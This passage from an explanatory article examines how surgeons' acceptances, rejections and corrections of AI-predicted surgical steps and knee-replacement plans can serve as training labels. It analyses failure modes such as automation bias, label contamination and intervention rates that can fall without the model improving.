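# Learning from surgeons' corrections: human feedback as a training signal for predicting surgical steps, and how it fails

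## Predicted surgical steps and what a surgeon's response tells the model

Procedure prediction is the task of predicting the next step or steps of an operation from video, instrument data, patient data or a plan. A step is a named unit of surgical work, such as placing a clip; several steps make a phase. When a screen shows the prediction during the operation, the surgeon can accept it (let it stand), reject it, or alter it by substituting another step. Developers can then train the model on these responses. This is attractive largely because it is cheaper than labeling video by hand, which normally requires someone with surgical knowledge to label each action, whereas a surgeon who responds to a prediction produces a label as a by-product.

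Gallbladder removal is a common test case because surgeons perform it in a fairly standard order and plenty of video exists. The surgeon usually works through small incisions and watches a camera image. Before removing the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close and cut its artery and the cystic duct, which connects it to the main bile duct. To avoid clipping the wrong duct, surgeons place the clips only after clearing away enough tissue to identify both structures, a state they call the critical view of safety.

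*SWAG* (Boels, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that follows this operation on video. It takes one frame per second from the previous 24 minutes and outputs the current phase and a forecast for each coming minute. It identified the current phase correctly 88.3% of the time. Its forecasts for the next 20 minutes had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, of 32.1%. A much cruder method, which drew each future phase according to how often it occurred that far after the current phase in the training videos, scored 39.5%. This operation is so regular that the current phase and the number of minutes ahead are already strong predictors. On hysterectomy, which varies more, the model scored 41.3% and the cruder method 34.3%.

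Predicting single actions is no easier. In *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that recognised the current action in 90.77% of gallbladder clips. They then asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in 2024, for up to three candidates for the next action, giving it a description of the operation and its safety rules, four earlier actions and the latest clip. The first candidate was right 34.00% of the time, and one of the three was right 71.29% of the time. Three different random guesses would include the right action 60% of the time, because only five kinds of action occur in the stretch of surgery they tested. A newer model might well score higher.

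Recognition errors also affect prediction. If the errors were independent, all five actions in the history would be correct about 62% of the time (0.9077 to the fifth power). *Predicting future surgical steps during MCA aneurysm clipping using a multimodal transformer*, a feasibility study of an operation on a bulging brain artery, avoids this problem by giving its model human labels for the earlier steps, so its forecasts of the next 60 seconds are a best case.

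Predicting the next surgical action is harder than recognizing the current one, and it may also have several defensible answers. The current action is visible in the video, so two careful annotators should mostly agree on it. Moving the instruments is a separate task that requires a policy, the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A predictor can output "clipping" without specifying where the clip should go or how hard to squeeze. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to a review by Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

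### The feedback loop

When the model predicts a step, such as "clip the cystic duct", a screen displays the prediction and the surgeon accepts, rejects or alters it. Software records the prediction, the video that led up to it and the surgeon's response. Once there are enough records, the developers retrain the model, and surgeons respond to the retrained model's predictions in the next operations.

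Gomaa, Feld and colleagues (2023) outlined a loop of this kind for surgical robots in *Teach Me How to Learn*, but did not build it. The surgeon would demonstrate, judge the robot's output and give feedback. Xu and colleagues list the lack of continuous learning among the limitations of their system. Most published work on gallbladder removal stops at prediction or display.

Studies differ in whether surgeons see the model's predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of systems that identify anatomy around the gallbladder, describes studies in which surgeons saw the computer's landmarks during 10 and 20 operations. Another system, SurgFlow, ran for three cases in shadow mode, in which the model predicts while the surgeon operates but nobody acts on its predictions. SurgFlow's predictions were also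 hidden from the surgeon. Shadow mode yields no acceptances or rejections, but the surgeon's actual next step still provides a label that the model has not influenced. The review also notes that the live studies reported surgeon overrides inconsistently, although anyone hoping to retrain a model on overrides needs a record of them.

Three problems can disrupt this feedback loop. Compounding error occurs when one mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation, where further mistakes are more likely. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it later encounters. Pescio and colleagues point out the risk that a model from one hospital will lose accuracy at another. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

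### What each response is worth

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the recorded answer. Let x stand for everything the model received, such as video and earlier steps, and let p(y|x) be the probability it gave to step y. For an accepted or altered step the loss is

−log p(y|x),

where y is the step that the surgeon let stand or put in its place. This is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and Boels and colleagues used a weighted form of it with labels from existing datasets. The loss is small if the model already favoured y and large if it gave y little chance.

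A rejection names no right answer, so it needs another formula. If the surgeon rejects a prediction q, the natural loss is

−log(1 − p(q|x)),

which falls as the model gives q less probability.

Suppose the model gives clipping a probability of 0.6, dissection 0.3 and coagulation 0.1. If the surgeon accepts "clipping", the loss is 0.74 bits (using base-2 logarithms), and the model changes little because clipping already had the highest probability. Changing the prediction to "coagulation" gives a loss of 3.32 bits and pushes the model strongly towards that step. Rejecting "clipping" gives a loss of 1.32 bits, but the size of this loss matters less than which steps it favours. In an ordinary classifier, the loss raises the scores of the remaining steps in proportion to their existing probabilities. Ruling out clipping entirely would leave dissection at 75% and coagulation at 25%. If the surgeon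 wanted coagulation, the rejection has therefore mostly strengthened dissection, which is also wrong.

Naming the right step gives the model more information than rejecting a wrong one, and the difference grows with the number of possible steps. One gallbladder dataset used to train a robot has 17 tasks. If all 17 are equally likely to come next, learning which one is right removes log2(17) bits of uncertainty, about 4.1. Learning that a particular one is wrong leaves 16 candidates and removes only log2(17/16) bits, about 0.09. Identifying the right step by rejection alone could take 16 different rejections in the same situation, which is too many to ask of a surgeon. Rejecting a prediction that the model held with 95% confidence provides more information, about 4.3 bits, but still doesn't identify the right step.

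Accepting a prediction and altering it both give the model a label for the correct step, and the loss function treats the two labels the same way. They are equally informative only if the surgeon checked the prediction. A surgeon who accepts every prediction without looking would also accept a wrong one, so those acceptances carry no information about the operation. The loss function does not distinguish them from checked acceptances, so retraining treats the model's own guess as an expert's answer. When a clinician accepts a wrong guess, it enters the training data as the right answer, which is called label contamination. The value of acceptances therefore depends on how often clinicians let wrong predictions through, which is an empirical question.

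### Why an alteration is hard to interpret

A surgeon who changes a predicted step has at least looked at it and disagreed, but the change doesn't show why. The model may have been wrong, or the surgeon may prefer a different order or technique. The surgeon may also have information that the model never received, such as a finding on a scan taken before surgery or how strongly the tissue resists the instrument.

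Xu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o recommended further dissection but the operating surgeon placed a clip. Two other surgeons, one in Hong Kong and one in Singapore, reviewed the case and also preferred dissection. The researchers attribute the difference to the operating surgeon's more lenient reading of the critical view of safety. The video came from an existing dataset, so the surgeon was not responding to a prediction. In a live loop, though, the software would have recorded an alteration from "dissection" to "clipping". Training on that alteration would have taught the model to recommend clipping sooner, on a less complete view of the anatomy, which would have made the model worse by both reviewers' standard.

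Asking more surgeons may not settle such cases. Across 98 samples, GPT-4o's first candidate matched the Hong Kong surgeon's first choice 66.33% of the time and the Singapore surgeon's 60.20% of the time, far above its 34.00% agreement with what happened next in the videos. This might mean that many apparent errors were reasonable choices, but the reviewers read the model's answer before giving their own preferences, and it may have swayed them. A fairer test would collect the surgeons' choices before showing them the model's answer.

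Some actions can also come earlier or later without affecting the outcome, so Xu and colleagues computed a relaxed score, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches either of the next two actions. With three candidates allowed, accuracy rose from 71.29% to 90.58%. That isn't much evidence on its own, since three random guesses out of five would include at least one of two different actions 90% of the time. Still, a difference in order can be recorded as an error in the training data, as when a surgeon replaces "retract the tissue" with "dissect" and then retracts a few seconds later. Boels and colleagues name the assumption of a single valid future as a limitation of their own work. Cross-entropy training with one recorded answer per example makes the same assumption.

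### How surgeons correct human trainees

Recordings from teaching operations show what surgeons say when they aren't limited to a button with three responses. The operations used the da Vinci Xi, a robot that a surgeon controls from a console. For *Development of a Classification System for Live Surgical Feedback*, Wong, Chu and colleagues (2023) put wireless microphones on the surgeons and synchronised the sound with the camera image. They transcribed every remark that a trainer intended to change what the operating trainee was thinking or doing. Their first analysis covered 3,711 remarks from 29 operations, about 128 per operation. The collection later grew to 4,210 remarks from 33 operations. The first 29 operations all took place at one institution, with four attending surgeons, so the data may largely reflect the habits of a few people.

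Only a minority of the remarks concern the choice of step. Kocielnik, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Multimodal Fusion for Surgical Feedback Classification*, give counts for a version with 3,912 remarks, in which one remark can belong to several types:

| Type of remark | What it concerns | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How to carry out a task, including exposure and handling of instruments | 3,223 | 82% |
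| Anatomic | Structures and landmarks | 1,104 | 28% |
| Procedural | Timing and order of steps | 817 | 21% |
| Visual aid | Pointing or drawing on the image | 303 | 8% |
| Praise | A positive remark | 262 | 7% |

"You can switch to the left side now" is procedural, so a system that predicts surgical steps could use it as a label. "Keep cinching. Don't stop" is about how to perform a step the trainee has already chosen correctly. A feedback loop that stores only step names would not record most of what these trainers were teaching.

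A transcript without the video would also be poor training material, because the words alone carry little information. The average remark is about eight words long, and some are as short as "Buzz it", which makes sense only to someone looking at the same bleeding vessel. Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback*, used a language model to extract the instrument, the action and the tissue from each of the 4,210 remarks. They found an instrument in 8.2% of them, an action in 20.8% and a tissue in 12.2%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because their method discards rare terms.

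The trainee's reply can also mislead, because a trainee can acknowledge a correction without acting on it. *Multi-Modal Self-Supervised Learning for Surgical Feedback Effectiveness Assessment* (2024) reports that trainees answered 46.2% of 4,204 remarks with a verbal acknowledgement, such as "okay". Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, had GPT-4o rate all 4,210 remarks for qualities such as clarity and urgency. Remarks that told the trainee specifically what to do were more often followed by a visible change in behaviour (a rate ratio of 1.22, where 1 means no association). Remarks that invited reflection were less often followed by a change (0.72) and more often by an acknowledgement (1.34). The researchers point out that such remarks are meant to encourage longer-term insight, so the lack of an immediate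 change doesn't mean they failed.

Trainers often didn't say whether they were satisfied with a trainee's response. Wong and colleagues found 2,819 remarks after which the trainee changed course or acknowledged the advice. The trainer then voiced approval in 558 cases, disapproval in 66, and neither in the rest, which made up more than three quarters of the total. Some of that silence must have meant satisfaction, but some may have meant that the trainer was already watching the next movement. Software that counts silence as acceptance would record both as acceptance.

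Sometimes the trainer stopped talking and took over the controls. The equivalent with a robot that acts by itself is an intervention, in which the surgeon takes control while the robot is acting or about to act. A takeover does not always indicate a mistake. Wong and colleagues record takeovers for safety, for instance when a trainee could not find a bleeding vessel, but also to demonstrate a technique, check the quality of the work or perform a step beyond the trainee's ability. Attending surgeons made safety takeovers about four times as often with fellows as with residents, although fellows are more experienced. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that fellows were getting harder work, closer to the limit of their ability. Similarly, a model that surgeons trusted with difficult steps might collect more interventions than a worse model that they kept to easy ones.

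## A patented robot that predicts the surgeon's next action

US patent 11,389,248, issued in July 2022 to the Seattle company IX Innovation, covers the whole feedback loop, from predicting the next step to retraining on the surgeon's response. *Surgical Robot Evolution and Handoff* (Roh, Esterberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that a surgeon and a machine-learning model control jointly. The surgeon can perform the entire operation or leave some or all of it to the model.

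A patent describes a design and is not evidence that anyone built the system or that it works. Applications often contain prophetic examples, which "describe experiments that have not in fact been performed", according to the Federal Register's *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021). Inventors don't have to build anything before applying, because filing counts as a "constructive reduction to practice" under the US patent office's manual for examiners, the MPEP, in *Reduction to Practice* (2022). According to another section of the MPEP, filing is not in itself evidence of an actual reduction to practice.

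Roh and colleagues describe the loop without giving trial results, and their percentages are illustrations. When IX Innovation (2023) announced the patent, it called itself a "medical IP creation and monetization company" and mentioned no working robot. The design is still worth studying because it makes explicit several choices anyone building such a loop would face.

### Training: predict, watch, compare

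The design includes a database of past operations, each divided into actions. An action is one or more physical movements of the robot. Widening an incision can be a single action, or the use of each progressively larger dilator can count as a separate one. The patent's example table divides part of a spinal operation into imaging the site, aligning the tool, making the incision, widening it, exposing the vertebrae and preparing the bone for a screw. Each row also lists the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and bleeding before and after the action, along with an identifier for the surgeon.

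In training, the robot predicts the surgeon's next action, including the tool, its path and its speed. The surgeon then acts, while cameras follow the surgeon's hands and sensors in the tools measure position and force. Software compares the action with the prediction and updates the model. It saves the prediction, the surgeon's action and whether the two matched, and then the robot predicts the next action. Training can take place during surgery on a patient, on a cadaver or in a simulator.

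A mismatch therefore comes with a record of what the surgeon did instead, so it is as informative as an alteration. Roh and colleagues do not specify whether the surgeon sees the prediction at this stage. If the surgeon does not, the robot is running in shadow mode, and the data has gaps because the robot never reaches the situations its own mistakes would create.

The patent's main example is a pedicle screw, which surgeons drive through a narrow bridge of bone at the back of a vertebra. The robot predicts that the surgeon will insert the screw perpendicular to the surface of the bone. In one version, the surgeon inserts it at the predicted location but at a 75-degree angle.

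Whether that is a match depends on what the software compares. The surgeon performed the predicted step in the predicted place, so a system that stores only step names would count the prediction as correct. But the angle is off by 15 degrees, which would put the tip of a screw driven 40 mm deep about 10 mm from its predicted position. Roh and colleagues write that the prediction is incorrect if the surgeon's movements are "different", but they don't give a tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary, since no two hand movements are identical. This prediction would be correct with a tolerance of 20 degrees but not 10, so an accuracy figure for such a robot would mean little unless the tolerance were also reported.

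The model itself could learn from the screw without any cut-off. Roh and colleagues propose a regression model, which outputs quantities such as an angle instead of choosing from a list. A common loss for regression is the squared error, which would be 225 for a miss of 15 degrees and only 4 for a miss of 2 degrees. But squared error favours averages. If half the surgeons in the database insert the screw at 90 degrees and half at 75 in otherwise identical cases, the prediction with the lowest loss is 82.5 degrees, an angle none of them chose.

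A prediction can also match the surgeon's action and still be wrong. The design allows for this by letting a reviewer annotate a past case with the action the surgeon should have taken, which the software then compares with its prediction. Such a review could have caught the early clip in the gallbladder video that two outside surgeons disagreed with. But it requires the expert labeling that learning from surgeons' responses was supposed to avoid.

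### The safety check and the 97% threshold

Before the robot acts by itself, software calculates a confidence score for the planned action. In the patent's example, the robot is about to widen an incision to 1.5 inches to reach the spine. The score is 94% and the threshold is 97%, so a sound, a light or a vibration prompts the surgeon to take over. The surgeon can do the step by hand and then return control to the robot, or confirm that the planned action is right, which overrides the score and lets the robot carry on.

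If the score is above the threshold, the robot announces the action through speech, text or an animation. The surgeon can delay it to take a closer look, or take control if it seems dangerous. Roh and colleagues give the example of a screw lined up so that it could press on the spinal cord. (They also write that an action can be "deemed safe if it is contrary to the surgeon's clinical judgement", which must be a slip for "unsafe".)

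Only the surgeon judges whether an action is safe. The robot's score estimates whether the planned action is what this surgeon would do next, based on a profile built from the surgeon's earlier operations. If a surgeon consistently follows a risky habit, the robot could reproduce it with a very high score. Roh and colleagues describe a case in which the surgeon steps in because an action looks unsafe, despite its score of 98%.

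The threshold matters a great deal, but the patent does not explain how to choose it. Elsewhere it suggests 90%, or 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and either would have let the 94% action go ahead without a prompt. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that actions scored at 97% match the surgeon's choice 97% of the time. Then about 3 in 100 actions that only just pass a 97% threshold would differ from what the surgeon would have done. With a threshold of 90% it would be about 10, and with 0.7 about 30. If the scores are too high, more actions would differ at each threshold.

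The threshold also determines what kind of feedback the developers get. The surgeon has to perform or confirm the step when the model's confidence is below the threshold, but may do nothing when it is above. The model's confident mistakes are therefore the least likely to receive a label that somebody has checked, even though correcting them would change the model most.

### Is silence acceptance?

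For an operation, the software loads the surgeon's profile and lists at least the next three actions. Each planned action goes through the safety check. If the surgeon intervenes, the software draws up a new list. Otherwise, the robot performs the action, checks the patient's condition, updates the database and continues this way until the operation is finished.

Silence therefore has the same effect on the robot's movements as acceptance, whether the surgeon studied the animation and agreed with it or was looking at another screen.

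Roh and colleagues' design makes it easy for training to treat silence the same way by accident, though they never state that it should. The robot's own actions go into the database that the model learns from. The example table has a column for the surgeon's identifier but none for whether the surgeon or the robot performed the action. A developer who copied that table could end up training the model on its own output, recorded as the surgeon's. Adding one column for who acted and another for whether the surgeon explicitly confirmed the action would largely fix this.

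Silence can also mean that the surgeon had no chance to object. The description of the safety check sets no minimum time between the announcement and the movement. In some versions of the design, the surgeon's controls are switched off while the robot operates, until the surgeon asks for control and the robot can safely stop. Waiting for a safe stop makes sense, because letting go of a half-inserted screw might be worse than finishing. But the record could then contain a completed action followed by a takeover, and software might attach the surgeon's objection to the wrong action.

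Requiring a positive response from the surgeon would make the record clearer. Barral, Habbecke and colleagues (2022), in the Verily Life Sciences patent *Systems and methods for prevention of surgical mistakes*, describe software that blocks a tool from moving when the anatomy expected at that step isn't visible. In one version, the surgeon must respond to an on-screen prompt acknowledging the blocked movement before the tool can make it. A surgeon could still respond out of habit, and a prompt before every action would be tiresome. Roh and colleagues require a positive response only when the score is low, which saves time but leaves high-scoring predictions unchecked.

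### What happens after an intervention

The simplest use of interventions in the patent is to retrain the model on what the surgeon did after taking over. Roh and colleagues also describe training on interventions by several physicians. In addition, they describe counting a step as an intervention when the surgeon departs from the plan by more than a "deviation threshold", though they don't give a value for that either.

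They also propose giving the surgeon a questionnaire about the reasons for the intervention, possibly with images of the patient, and using the answers in retraining. The surgeon who chose 75 degrees for the screw might simply prefer that angle, or might have found a fracture that the scans had missed, which is another of the patent's examples. If it was a fracture, the model lacked information, and retraining it to use 75 degrees in ordinary patients would be a mistake. A questionnaire is a sensible way to try to tell these cases apart, provided the surgeon has the time and patience to fill it in. However, it follows an intervention, so it collects nothing about wrong actions that the surgeon let through.

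A third proposal is to fit a separate model to each surgeon, so that it mimics that surgeon's technique. This deals with the averaging problem, because a surgeon who always uses 75 degrees gets a model that predicts 75 degrees. It should also reduce interventions that come only from differences in taste. However, each model has far fewer operations to learn from, and it copies the surgeon's mistakes along with the preferences. These mistakes would rarely show up as interventions, because surgeons are unlikely to stop a robot for doing what they would have done themselves.

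Patient outcomes could reveal some of them. The database can store outcomes, and a physician can request retraining after a bad one. But an operation involves many actions, and a bad outcome doesn't show which one caused it.

### Why fewer interventions need not mean fewer errors

Roh and colleagues describe training the model on more surgical data until the surgeon intervenes less, then retraining it to keep the intervention rate at or below an acceptable level. The robot would then perform "a majority or substantially all" of its planned steps by itself. They suggest at least 95%, 97%, 98% or 99% of the steps.

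This sounds like a measure of quality, but the intervention rate depends on the surgeon as well as the robot. Let e be the error rate, the share of predictions that are wrong, and let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong predictions that the surgeon accepts. If surgeons never stop a correct step, the intervention rate is

e(1 − a).

The share of all steps that are wrong and go ahead anyway is e × a. This second number is what matters to the patient, but the intervention log does not show it.

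Suppose that e is 10% and a is 50%, so that surgeons intervene in 5% of steps. The rate falls to 2.5% if the model's errors halve. It falls to exactly the same figure if the model doesn't improve at all and the false acceptance rate rises to 75%. For 1,000 planned steps, the numbers are:

| Situation | Wrong predictions | Stopped by the surgeon | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: e = 10%, a = 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
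| The model improves: e = 5%, a = 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| The surgeon checks less: e = 10%, a = 75% | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The starting point already meets the 95% target for autonomous steps, because the robot completes 950 of the 1,000 steps without interruption, although 50 of those are wrong. Each change raises the number completed without interruption to 975, which meets the 97% target. However, the robot carries out three times as many wrong steps in the last row as in the row above.

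The value of a could plausibly rise, because a surgeon who has watched the robot do hundreds of steps correctly has less reason to study the next animation. Roh and colleagues also list operating with "minimal supervision by an attending surgeon" among the advantages of their robot, and less supervision would presumably let more errors through. Those errors could then contaminate the labels used to train later models.

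The rate that Roh and colleagues want to reduce can include handoffs, the cases in which a low score makes the robot prompt the surgeon to take over. An even quicker way to reach their target is therefore to lower the score threshold from 97% to 90%, which would eliminate some handoffs, including the one in their own example, without the model learning anything.

The formula is a simplification, since surgeons do sometimes stop a correct step, for instance because they prefer a different order. If b is the share of correct steps that they stop, the intervention rate becomes

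e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b.

With the starting values and b at 2%, the rate is 6.8%. A model that learned the surgeon's preferred order could reduce b to zero and the rate to 5%. The surgeon would have fewer pointless interruptions, but the number of wrong steps carried out would stay the same.

To find out why the rate fell, developers would need to look at steps that nobody stopped. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of them, using the kind of annotation the patent allows for. In 400 uninterrupted steps, they should find about 10 errors if the model had improved as in the table, and about 31 if the surgeon had only checked less. Developers could also show surgeons deliberately wrong actions in a simulator. The share they accept is an estimate of a, and dividing the intervention rate by (1 − a) then gives e. This assumes that surgeons are as attentive in the simulator as in the operating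 room, and that they rarely stop correct steps.

### A later application that logs more

*Integrated AI-Powered Adaptive Robotic Surgery System* (2025), a patent application published in November, describes a similar loop with better record-keeping. It too presents a design without evidence of a working system. The screen shows the surgeon several possible pathways, each with an estimated complication risk, a time to completion and a distance from risky anatomy. The surgeon can select one, annotate it or override the system, and software logs the chosen pathway and any deviation from it.

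Selecting a pathway is better evidence of a decision than silence, because the surgeon has to act. But the selection shows only which of the offered options the surgeon preferred, and the risk estimates on the screen may influence it. The application also describes software that would sort deviations by reason into intentional, unintentional and adaptive ones, using the surgeon's annotations and the context. This sorting would be useful if it were reliable, because unintentional slips are poor examples for a model to copy.

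The application also includes an audit log that stores the model's outputs, the surgeon's overrides, the outcomes and the version of the model that was running. Retraining changes the model, so the version number is needed to identify which model a surgeon overrode. Software then checks for statistically significant deviations over time as a sign of drift, a gradual decline in how well the model fits its cases, and can trigger retraining or retire the model.

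Overrides alone would be a weak drift detector, for the same reason that they are a weak measure of progress. Suppose the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% because the hospital starts to treat a different mix of patients, while the false acceptance rate rises from 50% to 75%. The intervention rate would stay at 5%, so a detector based only on overrides would show no change. But the share of steps that are wrong and carried out anyway would triple, from 5% to 15%. The logged outcomes might eventually reveal this, if enough of those errors caused harm that somebody recorded.

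## Knee replacement plans learned from surgeons' corrections

Surgeons also correct computer-generated plans before an operation, when they have time to study them. In a knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the thigh bone (femur) and shin bone (tibia) and covers the remaining bone with metal implants. A planning company can propose where the implants should go, and the surgeon edits the proposal before approving it. In *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022) used these edits to train models that predict the plan a particular surgeon will approve. Unlike the patented robot, these models have been built, and their data came from 5,409 real operations.

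For each operation, the researchers had both the default plan and the version the surgeon approved. The 39 surgeons worked at 38 hospitals and operated between September 2019 and October 2020. Lambrechts and colleagues declare that two of the four authors, Lambrechts and Wirix-Speetjens, were employees of Materialise, the Belgian company that makes the planning software. The company has a commercial interest in plans that surgeons rarely need to change. Outsiders can't easily check the results because a contract limits what data the company can share.

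### What a plan specifies

A plan has 14 values, seven for each implant: its size, three angles, and three positions or cutting depths. One of the angles is how far the top of the tibia slopes backwards. According to Lambrechts (2019), then a research engineer at Materialise, the company builds a 3D model of the knee from a scan and proposes a plan, which the surgeon can change before approving. The company then prints guides that help the surgeon place the implants as planned.

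The default plan follows fixed rules, although surgeons disagree about how to align a knee. Mechanical alignment aims for a straight line through the hip, knee and ankle, whereas kinematic alignment aims to restore the alignment the patient had before arthritis. Lambrechts and colleagues cite Okada and colleagues, who found that 41 of 45 default plans (91.1%) needed changes, and Pietsch and colleagues, who found that surgeons took eight minutes on average to correct a plan.

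Each correction is an alteration that specifies the angle, depth or size the surgeon wanted, though not the reason.

### From the default plan to a prediction

The models receive 149 features for each knee. Some describe the bones, including the positions of 26 landmarks and how each bone's shape differs from the average. Others describe how the default implants would fit, such as how far an implant would stick out past the bone, where it can irritate soft tissue. The values in the default plan are also features, so a model can learn a surgeon's approved plan as the default plus a change.

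The researchers fitted separate models for each surgeon, training on a random 70% of that surgeon's cases and testing on the other 30%. Every surgeon had at least 75 cases, but one with exactly 75 would have only about 52 for training. With 149 features and 52 cases, ordinary linear regression could fit every training case perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) deals with this by discarding most of the features. For one planned value y, such as the size of the femoral implant, it looks for the coefficients θ that minimise

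½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·θ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|,

where xᵢ holds the features of case i. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second adds a penalty for every coefficient in proportion to its size. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated and suitably scaled features, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ and sets any coefficient smaller than λ to zero. If λ is 0.3, a coefficient of 1.2 becomes 0.9, while a coefficient of 0.2 becomes zero and its feature drops out. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on nine tenths of the training cases and checking the predictions on the remaining tenth. For femoral implant size, the most important features for most surgeons included the default size, the width of the femur and the overhang of the implant, which makes clinical sense.

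LASSO is linear, so the researchers used it only to choose features. They passed these to support vector regression, which can also fit curves. Its prediction for a new knee with features x has the form

b + Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

The exponential equals 1 if the new knee is identical to past case i and falls towards zero as they become less alike, so similar past cases have the most influence. Training ignores errors smaller than a set margin and penalises larger ones in proportion to the excess. The researchers also tried a variant less sensitive to unusual cases, along with two other forms of LASSO. For each surgeon and each planned value, they used whichever combination did best in cross-validation.

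### What the 39.7% measures

On the test cases, the models' plans were closer than the default plans to what the surgeons had approved:

| Average over surgeons | Default plan | Model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections needed per plan | 7.13 | 3.76 |
| Femoral implant size correct | 68.4% | 82.2% |
| Tibial implant size correct | 73.1% | 85.0% |

The paper gives the average reduction in corrections as 39.7%. A later review, *Reliability of artificial intelligence in predicting total knee arthroplasty component sizes* (Salman, Khatkar and colleagues, 2023), quotes this percentage next to the averages of 3.76 and 7.13, but a drop from 7.13 to 3.76 is 47%.

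The review copied the numbers correctly, since the original paper prints all three in one sentence. The difference almost certainly comes from the order of averaging. Lambrechts and colleagues report the 39.7% with a standard deviation of 22.9%, which suggests that they calculated a percentage for each surgeon and then averaged the percentages. The 47% is the fall in the group's average number of corrections. Suppose one surgeon goes from 12 corrections to 6 and another stays at 2. Their reductions of 50% and 0% average 25%, but the average number of corrections falls from 7 to 4, which is 43%. The real data has the same pattern, because surgeons who corrected the default more tended to benefit more. The 39.7% is therefore the better guide to what an average surgeon could expect.

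The researchers counted one correction for every half millimetre, every half degree and every change of implant size, so turning an implant by 2 degrees counts as four corrections, even though a surgeon could do it in one step. Halving the number of corrections would therefore not necessarily halve the eight minutes of editing, and the study did not measure planning time.

Salman and colleagues list the sizes recorded in the operating room as the standard for comparison, but Lambrechts and colleagues compared the predictions with the sizes in the approved plans. Surgeons sometimes change their minds during the operation, so the reported accuracies may not hold for the implanted sizes. In a study by Schotanus and colleagues that the paper cites, corrected plans matched the implanted sizes in more than 90% of cases, against about 80% for default plans. This is some evidence that the corrections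 are worth learning from, although the surgeon who corrects the plan usually also chooses the implant.

### How much is just a fixed habit?

The models improved on the default for 37 of the 39 surgeons and matched it for the other two, who rarely changed anything. The improvement had almost no correlation with a surgeon's number of cases (−0.095), but it correlated with how much the surgeon changed the value they corrected most (0.69). The researchers attribute this to large, consistent changes being easier to learn.

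Much of the gain may therefore come from applying the same correction to nearly all of a surgeon's plans. If a surgeon adds 2 degrees of slope to nearly every default plan, a program could add those 2 degrees without any information about the patient's bones. The researchers compared their methods with the unmodified default and with each other, but not with the default plus each surgeon's usual correction. That comparison would have been easy to make, and it matters because crude baselines can perform surprisingly well, as they did in forecasting the phases of gallbladder removal.

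The random split also means a model could train on a surgeon's plans from October 2020 and predict plans from the year before. In practice, it would have to predict future plans, which is harder if the surgeon's approach is changing. The researchers recognise that approaches change and suggest updating the models as surgeons plan more cases.

### No surgeon corrected the model's plans

Surgeons in the 2022 study corrected only the manufacturer's default. They had approved their final plans before the models existed, and the researchers counted the steps that separated each model's plan from the approved one. The figure of 3.76 is therefore an estimate of how many corrections surgeons would need to make to reproduce their earlier plans exactly.

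Lambrechts, Ganapathi and Wirix-Speetjens (2020) came closest to a live test in a smaller, earlier study, *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence based Preoperative Plans for Total Knee Arthroplasty*. They trained a model on 90 of Ganapathi's cases. For each of another 20 cases, Ganapathi scored three unlabelled plans in random order: the default plan, the model's plan and the plan he had approved earlier. Scores ran from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (no corrections needed). The default plans averaged 2.9, the model's 4.5 and his own 4.8.

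The model's plans were clearly better than the defaults by this surgeon's standards. The paper also describes them as comparable to the corrected plans, because the difference between 4.5 and 4.8 was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). With only 20 cases, that result is weak evidence that the two sets of plans were equally good. Ganapathi preferred his own plan in nine cases and the model's in three, and thought that nine of the model's 20 plans needed some correction. He was also a co-author. In addition, scoring a plan is different from editing it and then operating with it.

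He gave four of his own approved plans a 4, meaning he would now change them. His standards may have varied from day to day, or he may have settled for those plans because of his starting point.

### Anchoring on the default

Anchoring is the tendency for a final judgement to stay close to its starting point. A surgeon who edits a default plan may stop once it is acceptable, leaving it closer to the default than a plan they would have drawn up from scratch.

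Suppose a surgeon would ideally choose a slope of 3 degrees but accepts anything within 1 degree of that. The surgeon might stop at 2 degrees when starting from a default of 0, and at 4 degrees when starting from 7. The two approved plans for the same patient would then differ by 2 degrees, or four corrections by the study's count. That is more than the 3.76 corrections that separated the average model's plan from the approved one.

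Lambrechts and colleagues did not test for anchoring, so its size in their data is unknown. If it was substantial, the approved plans would be closer to the default than the surgeons really wanted, making the default look better than it is. The models would also have learned some of this bias, especially as the default plan is one of their inputs.

Once surgeons started from the model's plans, anchoring would bias them towards keeping those plans. They might then make fewer than 3.76 corrections even if the model had not improved, and a company could mistake the drop for an improvement. The plans they approved would also be less useful for retraining, because the model would have influenced its own labels.

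Researchers could measure anchoring by giving surgeons the same knee twice, several weeks apart, with a different starting plan each time. They would also have to allow for the surgeons' ordinary inconsistency. In a study by Schoenmakers and colleagues that the 2022 paper cites, five surgeons planned 40 cases repeatedly. Their agreement with their own earlier plans was only moderate for two of the planned values and poor for three, so even a perfect model of a surgeon's preferences would appear to need some corrections.

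### Surgeons' changes in later studies

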